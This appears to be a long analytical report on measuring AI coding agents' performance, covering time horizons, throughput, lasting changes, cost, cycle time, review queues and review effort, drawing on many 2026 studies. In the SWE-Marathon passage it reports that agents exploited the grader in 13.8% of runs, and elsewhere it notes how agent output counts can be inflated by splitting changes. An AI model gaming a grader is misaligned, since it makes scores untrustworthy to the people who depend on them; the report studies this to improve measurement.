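*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. The one-week figure is presumably a 50% horizon, in which case Astra would still fail about half of such tasks. Doubling every 3.6 months means a tenfold increase each year, compared with a little over threefold at the seven-month doubling time that METR first measured.

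Progress has been faster than an informed forecast predicted. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year and gave only a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. The working-week horizon is about 40 hours, although it was measured on a different suite from the one Cotra had in mind.

The human times in the new suite are mostly estimates. If they are no more accurate than METR's earlier ones, the true length of a single "40-hour" task could easily be 10 or 160 hours. Random errors partly cancel over many tasks, but a shared tendency to guess too high or too low would not.

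Agents did worse on work that required judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There are too few of these tasks to estimate a separate time horizon, but results on them show some improvement. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar".

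One likely reason for the difference is training. Developers improve models by rewarding them for correct results. This is easy when a program can check the answer quickly, as when a test suite shows within minutes whether a new function works. It is hard when success is vague or takes months to confirm, as with many engineering decisions. For example, a team may need a year to learn whether it chose the right database.

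SWE-Marathon uses even longer tasks, with 20 software tasks that would each take an expert 40 to 400 hours. No combination of model and harness scored above 30%. With only 20 tasks, a score of 30% is compatible with a true success rate between about 12% and 54% on similar work. Agents exploited the grader in 13.8% of runs, so scores on such long tasks are hard to trust unless someone also examines how the agent got its result.

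### Real research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published two days before METR's update, estimates how often coding agents complete the tasks that its own researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the following rates of completion without human help. The time bands are OpenAI's estimates of how long a person would take.

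| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures provide another test of the constant-failure model. Tasks in the longer band take about twice as long, so the model predicts that their success rate will be the square of the rate in the shorter band, or 5% in March and 21% in October. The actual rates were higher, at 13% and 35%, so success fell more slowly with length than a constant failure rate implies.

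The type of task mattered more than its length. In October, agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users, a gap of 54 points. The completion rate fell by 11 points from the shorter band to the longer one. A manager at OpenAI who knew only an agent's time horizon would predict its performance on either kind of work poorly.

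The rates are also far below what METR's results suggest. With a 50% horizon of 40 hours, an agent should succeed on about 95% of three-hour tasks if its failure rate is constant, or about 83% on a logistic curve with β = 0.6. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46%. The comparison is loose, because the researchers may have been using other models in October. Their tasks also depend on more background knowledge than METR's, and a task doesn't count as completed without help if a human makes even one correction. But according to Faisal, OpenAI acknowledges that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on the easily checked tasks in METR's original suite.

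Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at the higher reliability level of 80% success, horizons based on METR's chart are 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. Faisal gives Naam's figures for the real horizons as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

OpenAI's published rates make the 16 minutes plausible. A logistic curve through the two October rates, each placed at the middle of its band on a logarithmic scale, gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. However, the curve is based on two points, both for tasks of more than two hours, so the 80% horizon is an extrapolation to much shorter tasks.

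The factor of 33 is less certain. Naam estimated the models' horizons from their scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index instead of using METR's measurements. Naam also discusses the objection that some real tasks are impossible. Suppose nobody could complete 15% of the tasks researchers hand over, perhaps because the request is contradictory or the data no longer exist. An agent would then need to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Under the constant-failure model, that alone would cut its 80% horizon to a little over a quarter of what it would be if every task were possible. METR-based horizons would still be about nine times as long as OpenAI's after an adjustment of that size.

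## Throughput: from code written to changes that last

Throughput is the number of finished changes an agent produces per unit of time, such as a week. A company can't work it out from the agent's success rate alone. It depends on what the company counts as finished and what it counts as one change.

In the invented example, the agent proposes 900 changes in four weeks, or 225 a week. Engineers merge 135 a week, and about 128 of those go 30 days without a revert or an incident. The company could report any of these numbers as its throughput.

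### Units of output

Every common unit of output can rise while users gain nothing.

| Unit | How it can rise with no gain to users |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | The agent writes wordier code or copies in third-party files |
| Commits | The agent saves its work more often |
| Proposed changes | The agent splits one change into five, or proposes changes that nobody wants |
| Merged changes | The agent splits changes, or merges a fault and later merges the repair |
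| Releases | The team ships the same work in smaller instalments |
| Estimated hours of human work | The estimates are too high, or the work goes into a feature that nobody uses |

Lines of code are the easiest measure to inflate. At one organisation that Lyu and colleagues studied, AI-generated code grew from about 4 million lines a year to a projected 15 million a month, a 45-fold increase. The person they interviewed there could not put a value on the extra code, and thought the count was useful as a warning sign but not as a target. A few huge changes can also account for much of the total. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) examined 412 merged changes by Devin, and one of them contained 41.7% of the lines.

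Counting changes has a similar problem. Suppose the agent in the invented example splits every change into five. It proposes 1,125 changes a week and engineers merge 675, but users receive the same software. The failure rate also appears to improve, falling from 5% of merged changes to 1% if each of the 27 faults is in only one of the five parts. *EngThrive* (Houck, Bozarth and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's measurement system, which includes the number of pull requests completed per incident. If all 27 failures were incidents, splitting the changes would raise that number from 20 to 100. Smaller changes may be easier to review, but that benefit is much smaller than a fivefold increase in output.

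Mistakes can raise a count of merged changes, because a faulty change and its repair count as two. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that 69.6% of the verified repairs to agents' changes came from the agent that made the original change, so both usually add to that agent's total.

Most published company figures are counts of this kind. *Vibe Coding*, a 2026 review of AI-assisted programming, points out that Stripe's weekly number of agent-written changes and Google's share of AI-generated code measure volume, not value per hour of developers' time.

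### Estimated hours of human work

Measuring work in human hours avoids the splitting problem in principle, because a two-hour job split into five parts still adds up to two hours. But it is hard to estimate how long a person would have taken when no person did the work.

The most detailed attempt is Cognition's *Estimating the Productivity of an Autonomous AI Software Engineer* (2026), which measures Devin, a product Cognition sells. An AI agent reviews each completed Devin session. A session that produced pull requests counts only if at least one of them merged. The reviewing agent then estimates how long an engineer with the right expertise would have needed, leaving out Devin's detours and any part of the problem that the user had already solved in the request.

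Cognition compared the estimates with those of its customers, who said how long 258 sessions would have taken them without Devin. It used 25 sessions to develop the system and 233 to test it. On the test sessions, the correlation between the logarithms of the two sets of estimates was 0.74, and about half of the system's estimates were within a factor of two of the customer's. The number of lines changed predicted the customers' estimates much less accurately, explaining 27% of the variation (on a logarithmic scale, for the 129 sessions with line counts), compared with 54% for the full system on all the test sessions.

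The system's raw estimates were about half the customers', so Cognition roughly doubled them. Cognition calls the result conservative because the customers' total is still 1.4 times the corrected total. But it is conservative only relative to the customers' estimates, and some customers gave theirs in interviews with Cognition staff. If customers tend to overstate the time saved, the corrected total will be too high as well. The hours also include work with faults found after merging, and a company would still have to subtract the time its people spent briefing Devin and reviewing its changes.

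Epoch AI, which doesn't sell a coding agent, has made similar estimates for OpenAI's public Codex repository. It uses three AI models to estimate how long one experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each merged change. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor merged work estimated to take more than 24 hours, which nobody could do in a day unaided. If the estimates are roughly right, this is good evidence of a speed-up. But they cover only the time needed to reproduce each change, so unnecessary code could still raise the total.

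### What counts as lasting

A change that merges and then fails should not count as output, but researchers test for failure in very different ways. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues use two measures, one that counts only verified repairs as failures and one that counts any later fix to the same files. Of the 135 changes that the invented company merges each week, about 129 last 30 days by the first measure and 104 by the second.

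*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) looked for reverts over 90 days in public GitHub projects. The right-hand column below estimates, from Kraishan's merge and revert figures, how many of every 100 proposed changes were merged and not reverted.

| Author | Proposed | Merged | Reverted within 90 days | Lasting, per 100 proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 83% | 6.1% | 78 |
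| Human developers | 4,027 | 76% | 11.5% | 68 |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65% | 11.4% | 58 |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59% | 10.5% | 53 |
| Devin | 4,827 | 54% | 14.5% | 46 |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 43% | 12.5% | 38 |

Most of the differences in the last column come from the merge rate. Claude Code's changes were reverted slightly less often than people's, but a far smaller share of them merged. The table is a poor guide to which agent is best, because the data are from December 2024 to July 2025 and the agents worked on different tasks in different projects. The revert rates are approximate because Kraishan searched the history of each change's most-edited file for commit messages that mentioned a revert. That method misses faulty code that someone rewrote without mentioning a revert, and it could count a revert of some other change to the same file.

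Other researchers measure how long individual lines of code stay unmodified. This is a weaker test of quality, since people also modify good code to add features. The results also depend heavily on the method. Rahman and colleagues analysed the same 2,802 merged changes in 88 ways. Devin's code was modified at 0.90 times the rate of human code when every line counted equally, but at 1.19 times when every change counted equally. The difference came largely from one enormous change by Devin that developers had hardly modified.

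Their choice of error estimate mattered even more. When each line was treated as independent evidence, Devin's code appeared to be modified significantly sooner than human code in 15 of 22 comparisons across projects. But lines in the same project tend to change together. After allowing for that, only 3 comparisons still showed this result, about as many as when Rahman and colleagues shuffled the labels at random. The result was more consistent for agents that work under closer human supervision, mainly Copilot, whose code lasted longer than human code in 42 of 44 estimates. A company that reports "lasting" changes should therefore state what event means a change has not lasted, how many days it tracks the code, and whether it counts lines or changes.

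### The production-qualified change

In September 2026, Bhati proposed a stricter unit of output in *Beyond Code Generation*. A "production-qualified change" is one that has passed every gate the organisation requires for changes of its risk class. A correction to the documentation might need only an automated build, while a change to the payment system might need security scans, two reviewers and a trial release to a few users. In symbols, the score of change i is

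PQC_i = ∏ 1{g(i) = pass}, for every gate g in G_i

G_i is the set of gates for that change. Each term is 1 if the change passes the gate and 0 if it fails, so a single failure makes the whole product 0. Throughput over a period is the number of qualified changes divided by the length of the period:

PQC throughput = Σ PQC_i / time

The invented company's throughput is 135 qualified changes a week if its gates are its automated checks and human review. Adding a gate of 30 days without a revert or incident lowers throughput to about 128, and the company has to wait a month for the number. Bhati's definition includes "operational" gates but doesn't specify how long a change must run before it qualifies.

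The main advantage is that an agent can't raise the number by producing changes that fail the checks or that reviewers reject. Splitting one change into five still raises it, and so does removing a gate. Companies with different gates can't compare their totals. Errors in the gates also cause errors in the measure, just as a grader's errors cause errors in a benchmark score. The measure is a proposal that nobody has tested in the field. Bhati reports no new experiments and lists what best predicts whether a change will qualify and stay stable after release as an open research question.

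### From commits to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) provides the best evidence on how much extra code becomes shipped software. It combines public GitHub records with Microsoft's internal data on GitHub Copilot use, covering more than 100,000 developers. It covers three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types; interactive agents, which a developer supervises in real time; and autonomous agents, which take a task and return a pull request.

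Developers often try a new tool when they are starting a busy period, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the tool's effect. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a developer who never adopted the tool, had been about as active over the previous 12 weeks, and opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier. They used the earlier year because many apparent non-adopters in 2025 were probably using AI privately. They then compared how each pair's output changed from its own starting level. Their main estimates cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, after the first burst of experimentation.

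They also applied the method to two tools without AI. Subscribing to GitHub Pro had no lasting effect on commits, but adopting Docker, which packages software so it runs the same on different machines, raised them by 23%. Some of the measured effect of AI may therefore reflect busy periods or more ambitious developers, though interactive agents raised commits by much more, 109%.

| Output per developer | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three |
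|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | about +1,630% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | about +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | about +150% |
| Projects | +14% | +26% | +14% | about +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | No estimate | about +30% |

The main result is a gain of 180% in commits, but only 50% in projects and 30% in releases. "Projects" is the number of different repositories a developer contributes to in a week, finished or not.

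The 180% and 30% figures cover slightly different sets of tools. Demirer and colleagues don't estimate the effect of autonomous agents on releases, because those agents can't publish a release themselves and their contribution to the developer's releases is hard to isolate. For autocomplete and interactive agents alone, the estimates are 145% for commits and 30% for releases, still a large gap.

The release figure also comes from a small part of the sample. Each developer's output is measured against their own earlier average, so anyone with no releases in the 11 weeks before adoption had to be left out. Only 2,800 of about 17,300 Claude Code adopters remained. The estimate therefore misses any first releases that AI helped the others publish. The effect was 29% for Claude Code but close to zero for Codex and Copilot's interactive agent, although the last two estimates are imprecise.

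Finally, these figures are averages of individual percentage changes, and less active developers had the largest changes. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but the total rises by only 11%. An average gain of 180% therefore doesn't mean that a company's whole engineering department will make 180% more commits.

### The bottleneck account and its rivals

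Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by bottlenecks. Each stage of software production combines the output of the stage before with human work, such as reviewing, integrating and deciding what to release. If the amount of human work stays fixed, extra code is of limited use. Their model has a formula for how much of a gain passes from one stage to the next:

G_next = [θ G^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

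G is the factor by which output rises at one stage, and G_next is the factor at the next. θ is the share of a small percentage gain that passes through to the next stage. σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more input from the earlier stage can replace human work. The autocomplete data fit best with θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. A σ this far below 1 means that extra code is a poor substitute for human work.

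Autocomplete raised lines of code by a factor of 3.28. The formula predicts a 54% rise in the number of files changed, close to the observed 51%. Applied at every later stage, it predicts a 9% rise in releases, close to the observed 10%. In this model, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only 9%. Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, and Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the agents also helping with later stages, such as preparing pull requests.

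The model fits well, but it has two adjustable values and only five results to match, and it assumes that every stage works the same way. Demirer and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. The fall from commits to releases is much better established than the reason for it.

One rival explanation is that some of the extra code shipped after the study ended at week 30. The effect on releases grew gradually after adoption, as one would expect if some of the extra work had not shipped yet. Releases may also have become larger. A team that publishes once a month will still make 12 releases a year if it doubles the number of improvements in each.

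Commits may also overstate the initial gain. Demirer and colleagues found that average lines per commit did not fall, so developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. But if AI-written code is wordier, a commit of the same length may contain less work. In that case, the true gain in coding was below 180%, and less of it was lost before release.

Demand may matter too. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But each month's new apps together received no more ratings in their first three months than before, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings grew from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the new apps are worse or people have no more time for apps than before. A team with few users waiting for new features has little reason to release more often, however fast its agents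 write code.

The right response depends on which explanation is correct. If review is the bottleneck, freeing reviewers' time should increase releases. If releases are late, a company only needs to wait. If users don't want more software, neither step will help. The data predate many current agents. In the study, Claude Code's effect on commits rose sharply after the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the gains at later stages may have grown since.

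### Cost per lasting change

A company can often raise throughput by paying for more attempts, so a count of lasting changes needs to be reported with its cost. *Beyond Code Generation* lists the costs of delivering a change, from the model and its tools to automated checks, review, security, rework and incidents. Dividing the total of these costs by the number of lasting changes gives the cost per lasting change.

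For the invented company, suppose that model use costs $10 per task, checks cost $2 per proposed change, an engineer's time costs $100 an hour, and each failure takes ten hours to repair.

| Cost over four weeks | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Model use | 1,000 tasks × $10 | $10,000 |
| Automated checks | 900 changes × $2 | $1,800 |
| Review | 360 hours × $100 | $36,000 |
| Repairs and incidents | 27 failures × 10 hours × $100 | $27,000 |
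| Total | | $74,800 |
| Per lasting change | $74,800 ÷ 513 | $146 |

Model use is only 13% of the total cost. If the company switched to a model that cost half as much and the number of failures rose from 27 to 40, it would save $5,000 on the model and spend $13,000 more on repairs. The cost per lasting change would rise to $166.

The calculation includes the cost of failed attempts in the cost of each success. This matters because failed attempts cost more than successful ones, according to research reviewed in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), with the extra tokens going to retries and rereading the same files. The same review cites a 2.5-fold difference between harnesses in the cost of a merged feature when the model, feature and review standard were the same. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) also includes failed runs in its totals. In that benchmark,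 Grok 4.6 and GLM 5.3 completed similar shares of the work, but GLM used about 7.1 times as many tokens per success.

The same number of tokens can cost different amounts, because prices differ between models and types of token. In one experiment cited in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool output raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent took extra turns to recover the missing information.

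Costs also vary widely around the average. In *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding-agent sessions, the median session cost $0.61, the mean was $9.70, and the most expensive 1% cost $178 or more each. A company that budgeted for 1,000 sessions at the median price would set aside $610 and spend about $9,700.

To track this spread, Bhati proposes dividing the 95th-percentile cost by the median cost for comparable tasks. If a typical task costs $4 and one in 20 costs $40 or more, the ratio is 10. Comparing similar tasks is important because most of the spread in TraceLab probably comes from mixing quick questions with very long jobs.

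Costs vary much less when an agent repeats the same task. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that the most expensive run on a problem generally cost about twice as much as the cheapest. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), costs under fixed conditions typically varied by a factor of 1.34 either side of the average (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale). If costs follow a bell curve on that scale, the 95th-percentile cost is about 1.6 times the median. A much higher ratio within one class of tasks suggests that the class mixes very different jobs, or that the agent sometimes gets stuck and keeps spending. A spending limit per task would help with the second problem.

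These studies measure only the cost of running the agent. The full cost of a lasting change probably varies more, since one serious incident can cost more than thousands of agent sessions.

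## Cycle time and the wait for review

The invented company merges 135 changes a week whether each one takes a day or a month. Cycle time measures that delay as the elapsed time between a chosen start and a chosen end. Different choices of start and end can make the result several times longer or shorter.

### Where the clock starts and stops

Suppose one of the company's changes has the following history, in calendar hours.

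| Part | From | To | Elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent run | Monday 10:00, task assigned | Monday 10:30, change opened | 30 min |
| Automated checks | Monday 10:30 | Monday 11:00 | 30 min |
| Wait for review | Monday 11:00 | Tuesday 15:00 | 28 h |
| First review | Tuesday 15:00 | Tuesday 15:20 | 20 min |
| Rework and repeated checks | Tuesday 15:20 | Tuesday 16:00 | 40 min |
| Wait for a second look | Tuesday 16:00 | Wednesday 9:50 | 17 h 50 min |
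| Second review | Wednesday 9:50 | Wednesday 10:00, merged | 10 min |
| Wait for release | Wednesday 10:00 | Thursday 10:00, released | 24 h |

The cycle time is 72 hours from assignment to release, 47.5 hours from opening to merge, and 19 hours from first review to merge. If we count only the hours in eight-hour working days, the time from assignment to release is 24 hours.

The agent, the checks and the reviewer together take 2 hours and 10 minutes. The change waits for the other 97% of the cycle time, so an agent that worked twice as fast would save at most 35 minutes.

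Researchers rarely know when a developer first prompted an agent, because GitHub doesn't record it. They usually measure from the first commit or from when the pull request opens, but agents can open pull requests at different stages of their work. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025), in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, introduced AIDev, a dataset of agent-written pull requests on GitHub that many later studies use. They could measure GitHub Copilot's run time because Copilot opens its pull request before it finishes the work. Copilot's time from opening to merge therefore includes at least part of the run.

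*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses fuller records from a software company that had set out to double its merged changes per engineer with AI. It splits cycle time into coding (first commit to opening), pickup (opening to the first human review) and review (first human review to merge or closure). Bot reviews are excluded because bots often reply within seconds, so including them would make pickup look tiny and count the whole wait for a human as review time.

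After the company set its target, changes it labelled as AI-written took about 22% longer in total than other changes by the same author in the same month, after allowing for size. Coding was about 3% shorter, pickup 15% longer and review 20% longer. The number of review rounds hardly differed, so extra rework doesn't seem to explain the delay. The AI-written changes may have been harder in ways that size doesn't capture. The review phase also includes the time between a reviewer's first comment and their return, like the 17 hours and 50 minutes in the example.

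### The median and the long waits

A median describes the typical change but doesn't show how long the slow ones take. *Understanding Maintenance and Support in a Community-Driven Scientific Workflow Ecosystem* (2026) examined 49,770 pull requests, from both people and bots, to Galaxy, a platform for scientific computing. The median time to merge was 0.30 days, or about seven hours, but the mean was 9.51 days. A few very long waits can produce a gap that large.

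The 90th or 95th percentile, the time within which 90% or 95% of changes finish, shows how long those waits are. Li and colleagues found that half of Copilot's runs finished within 12.8 minutes and three-quarters within 18.5, but that the 95th percentile was over an hour. A developer who plans for 13 minutes will therefore wait more than an hour for about one run in 20.

A single median can cover two distinct groups of changes. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) reports that 57.7% of merged agent changes in AIDev merged within six minutes of opening, while those that drew a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. The overall median is therefore under six minutes and mostly reflects changes that never waited for a reviewer.

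Even a full set of cycle time percentiles needs to be measured repeatedly over time. *No Silver Bullets* (2025) concluded that a single snapshot of cycle time is a very coarse measure of how fast people work, because so many things affect how long one ticket takes.

### Changes that never merge

Most published merge times cover only the changes that merged. *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026), a peer-reviewed study of AIDev, covers 8,106 bug fixes by agents. Of these, 65.0% merged, 26.1% were closed without merging and 8.9% were still open, so a median merge time would leave out 35% of the fixes.

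At the invented company, 540 of 900 proposed changes merge. The usual median time to merge counts only those 540, so by that time 270 changes, or 30% of all proposals, have merged. Half of all proposals have merged when the 450th does, at the 83rd percentile of the merged changes' times. In Alam and colleagues' data, only 42.4% of Copilot's fixes had merged, so they had not yet reached the halfway point.

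Leaving out rejected changes often removes the slow ones. Galaxy's mean rises from 9.51 to 20.85 days when rejected changes are included, which implies that the rejected changes took about 111 days on average. In Alam and colleagues' sample of failed fixes, 27 of Devin's 50 had closed after a long period of inactivity.

One remedy is to measure time to decision, the time until a change is either merged or closed, as *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) does. This still leaves out changes that are open when the data end, including some that have waited longest.

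Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for patients who are still alive when a study ends, keeps the open changes in. A change that has been open for 30 hours is evidence that its merge time is more than 30 hours. Statisticians call such a case "censored". The Kaplan–Meier method estimates the share of changes still unmerged after time t as

S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ), for every merge time tᵢ up to t

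Here dᵢ is the number of changes that merge at time tᵢ, and nᵢ is the number still open and under observation just before tᵢ. Suppose six of ten changes merge, after 1, 2, 4, 8, 20 and 60 hours, and the other four are still open after 5, 10, 30 and 70 hours.

| Hours since opening | Event | Open and observed just before | Estimated share unmerged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Merge | 10 | 90% |
| 2 | Merge | 9 | 80% |
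| 4 | Merge | 8 | 70% |
| 5 | Data end for one change | 7 | 70% |
| 8 | Merge | 6 | 58% |
| 10 | Data end for one change | 5 | 58% |
| 20 | Merge | 4 | 44% |
| 30 | Data end for one change | 3 | 44% |
| 60 | Merge | 2 | 22% |
| 70 | Data end for one change | 1 | 22% |

The six merged changes took a median of 6 hours to merge. The Kaplan–Meier median is 20 hours, more than three times as long. This is the point at which the estimated share of changes still unmerged first drops below half.

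The method assumes that a censored change is as likely to merge as the others still open. That is reasonable for a change opened yesterday, but wrong for one that a maintainer has rejected. If maintainers had rejected the four changes in the example, the share that never merged would be 40%, and the table's 22% would be too low. The simplest fix is to keep rejected changes in the denominator and report, for example, the share of all proposed changes that merge within 24 hours.

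Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, applied a Cox survival model to 643,272 pull requests, of which 142,853 had not merged. The model compares how likely different kinds of open pull request are to merge at any given moment. Human-written pull requests that GitHub's AI reviewer had examined merged at a 4% higher rate than those it had not. Among bot-written pull requests, the ones it had examined merged at a 21% lower rate. Those bots mostly follow fixed rules, such as updating a library when a new version appears, so the result is weak evidence about coding agents.

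Comparisons also need equal follow-up. Russo's records of agents' changes ended in July 2025, while the records of human changes ran for another eleven months. When Russo applied the July cutoff to both, 8.1% of the human changes that had been counted as finished were reclassified as open.

### How a queue grows near capacity

In queueing theory, Little's law connects three long-run averages:

L = λW

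In Little's law, L = λW, L is the average number of open changes, λ is the number arriving per week, and W is the average time each one stays open, in weeks. If 90 changes are open on average and 180 arrive each week, the average time is half a week. The law holds for any pattern of arrivals and any order of review, as long as the backlog isn't steadily growing or shrinking. It also gives a quick check on a reported merge time, because the count of open changes includes those that will never merge.

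Little's law doesn't predict how W will change when more work arrives. For that, we need a model of the queue. The invented company sends 720 changes to review in four weeks, or 180 a week. Suppose its reviewers can handle 200 a week (written μ). In the simplest standard model, the mean time from joining the queue to the end of the review is

W = 1/(μ − λ)

With 180 arriving, that is 1/20 of a 40-hour working week, or 2 hours. With 195 arriving, it is 1/5 of the week, or 8 hours.

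| Arrivals per week | Share of capacity | Mean time | 90th percentile | Mean number in the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 75% | 48 min | 1.8 h | 3 |
| 180 | 90% | 2 h | 4.6 h | 9 |
| 190 | 95% | 4 h | 9.2 h | 19 |
| 195 | 97.5% | 8 h | 18.4 h | 39 |
| 199 | 99.5% | 40 h | 92 h | 199 |

An 8% rise in arrivals, from 180 to 195 a week, quadruples the time, because reviewers can't use the hours they spend idle to handle changes that later arrive together. With little spare capacity, they take a long time to clear each backlog. At 200 or more a week, the queue never reaches a steady average length.

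The model assumes that changes arrive independently and at random during working hours, and that reviewers take them in order. It treats the reviewers as one person whose review times average 12 minutes and follow an exponential distribution (many short reviews and a few long ones). It also assumes that each change needs one review, that nobody withdraws a change, and that the rates stay constant long enough for the queue to settle.

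Some of these assumptions matter little. If five engineers share the queue and each takes an hour per change, capacity is still 200 changes a week, and the mean times become about 2.5 and 8.5 hours. Rework matters much more, because if one review in ten sends the change back for another review, 180 new changes a week require 200 reviews, and the queue grows without limit. Agents can also submit many changes at once, which makes the wait longer than the formula predicts.

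A better agent can lengthen the wait for review by sending more work to the same reviewers. At He and colleagues' company, the volume of changes grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. The 90th percentile of cycle time rose through 2025 to a peak of about 66 hours.

### Merge times for agent-written changes

Li and colleagues report median times from opening to closing for changes to popular GitHub projects in the first half of 2025. The medians leave out changes that were still open.

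| Author | Merged | Median time, merged | Rejected | Median time, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human developers | 76.8% | 3.9 h | 16.1% | 27.6 h |
| OpenAI Codex | 65.3% | 0.3 h | 21.3% | 2.4 h |
| Devin | 48.9% | 2.2 h | 48.4% | 93.9 h |
| GitHub Copilot | 38.2% | 17.2 h | 32.1% | 4.6 h |
| Cursor | 51.4% | 2.4 h | 21.5% | 1.1 h |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 6.9 h | 32.7% | 1.8 h |

Devin looks faster than the human developers only when the rejected half of its work is left out, because maintainers took longer to reject its changes than to merge them. Copilot shows the opposite pattern, with rejections coming sooner than merges. The figures for Cursor and Claude Code rest on fewer than 150 changes each. Alam and colleagues, using a later version of the dataset, also found short and tightly grouped merge times for Codex and longer upper tails for Copilot and Devin. *How Do AI Coding Agents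 Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that, across all agents, agents' changes merged faster than people's, but the difference was statistically negligible.

Like merge rates, these times depend on the project as well as the agent. Russo found that differences between repositories accounted for about two-fifths of the variation in how long agents' changes took to merge or close, after controlling for the agent, the change and the project's visible features. For waits of several hours, the typical wait in a repository one standard deviation slower than average was about 2.8 times as long for agents' changes and 2.2 times as long for people's.

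Merge times have also lengthened. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) collected the full histories of 2,860 repositories. The median time to merge agent changes rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to between two and three hours in early 2026, while the median for human changes rose from about five hours to eight. Over the same period, the share of merged agent changes with no human review fell from more than half to about 12%. A manager who tracked only cycle time would have seen agents' work slow down without seeing that people were reviewing more of it.

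### Short waits and skipped review

Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) reports on 230 agent-written changes that were merged in public repositories in the month to 5 June 2026. Of these, 44.3% had no human reviewer other than the author.

| Agent | Changes with a human reviewer | Median time to merge |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 38.7% | 11 min |
| Devin | 41.7% | 17 min |
| Claude Code | 33.3% | 25 min |
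| GitHub Copilot | 78.3% | 43 min |
| Jules (Google) | 37.5% | 1.2 h |
| Cursor | 87.5% | 4.3 h |

The three agents with the shortest merge times had human reviewers on fewer than half of their changes, and the slowest agent had them on the highest share. Jules doesn't fit this pattern, and the sample is small, with 230 changes across six agents. But a median merge time of 11 minutes is hard to attribute to fast reviewing when more than 60% of the changes had no reviewer.

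Much of the gap between the 44.3% and Agarwal and colleagues' 12% probably comes from who counts as a reviewer. Amplifying excludes the change's author, who is often the developer who started the agent, while Agarwal and colleagues count that person's comments as human review. In their average project, the author was the only human in the discussion for 40.1% of agents' changes, and another 34.5% had no human review.

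AI reviewers complicate the count further. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 57.6% of agents' changes with a recorded review had been reviewed only by AI. It also cautions that a missing record doesn't prove that nobody looked, since a maintainer can read a change without commenting.

He and colleagues show how skipping review can lower a company's measured cycle time. The 90th percentile fell from its 66-hour peak in early 2026, but for changes on which a person had written review comments, it was still about 73 hours, compared with 63 before the surge in volume. The share of merged changes that got such a review had dropped from a peak of about 48% to 21%. The overall figure fell because more of the company's changes were bypassing the review queue, as Meta deliberately allows for low-risk changes.

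Splitting cycle time by phase and by type of review showed where the work was waiting and why the total had fallen. It could not show whether the unreviewed changes were right, because the cycle times could have been the same even if those changes were full of faults. He and colleagues had to look at reverts for that, and found that their share of all changes had declined slightly.

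## Review effort and total human time

Cycle time doesn't measure how much work people do while a change is open. At the invented company, reviews take 360 hours over the four weeks. Whether the agent saves human time depends on how long the engineers would have needed to do the same tasks themselves.

### Six ways to count review effort

GitHub doesn't record how long a person spends reading a change, so researchers usually count the traces that reviewers leave behind.

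| Measure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Minutes that reviewers log | Time they forget to log, and the cost of breaking off other work |
| Rounds of revision | The length of each round, and corrections the reviewer makes directly |
| Comments | Silent reading, and the difference between a typo and a design flaw |
| Lines in the reviewed changes | Whether anyone read them |
| Interruptions and corrections during the agent's run | Time spent watching the agent without stepping in |
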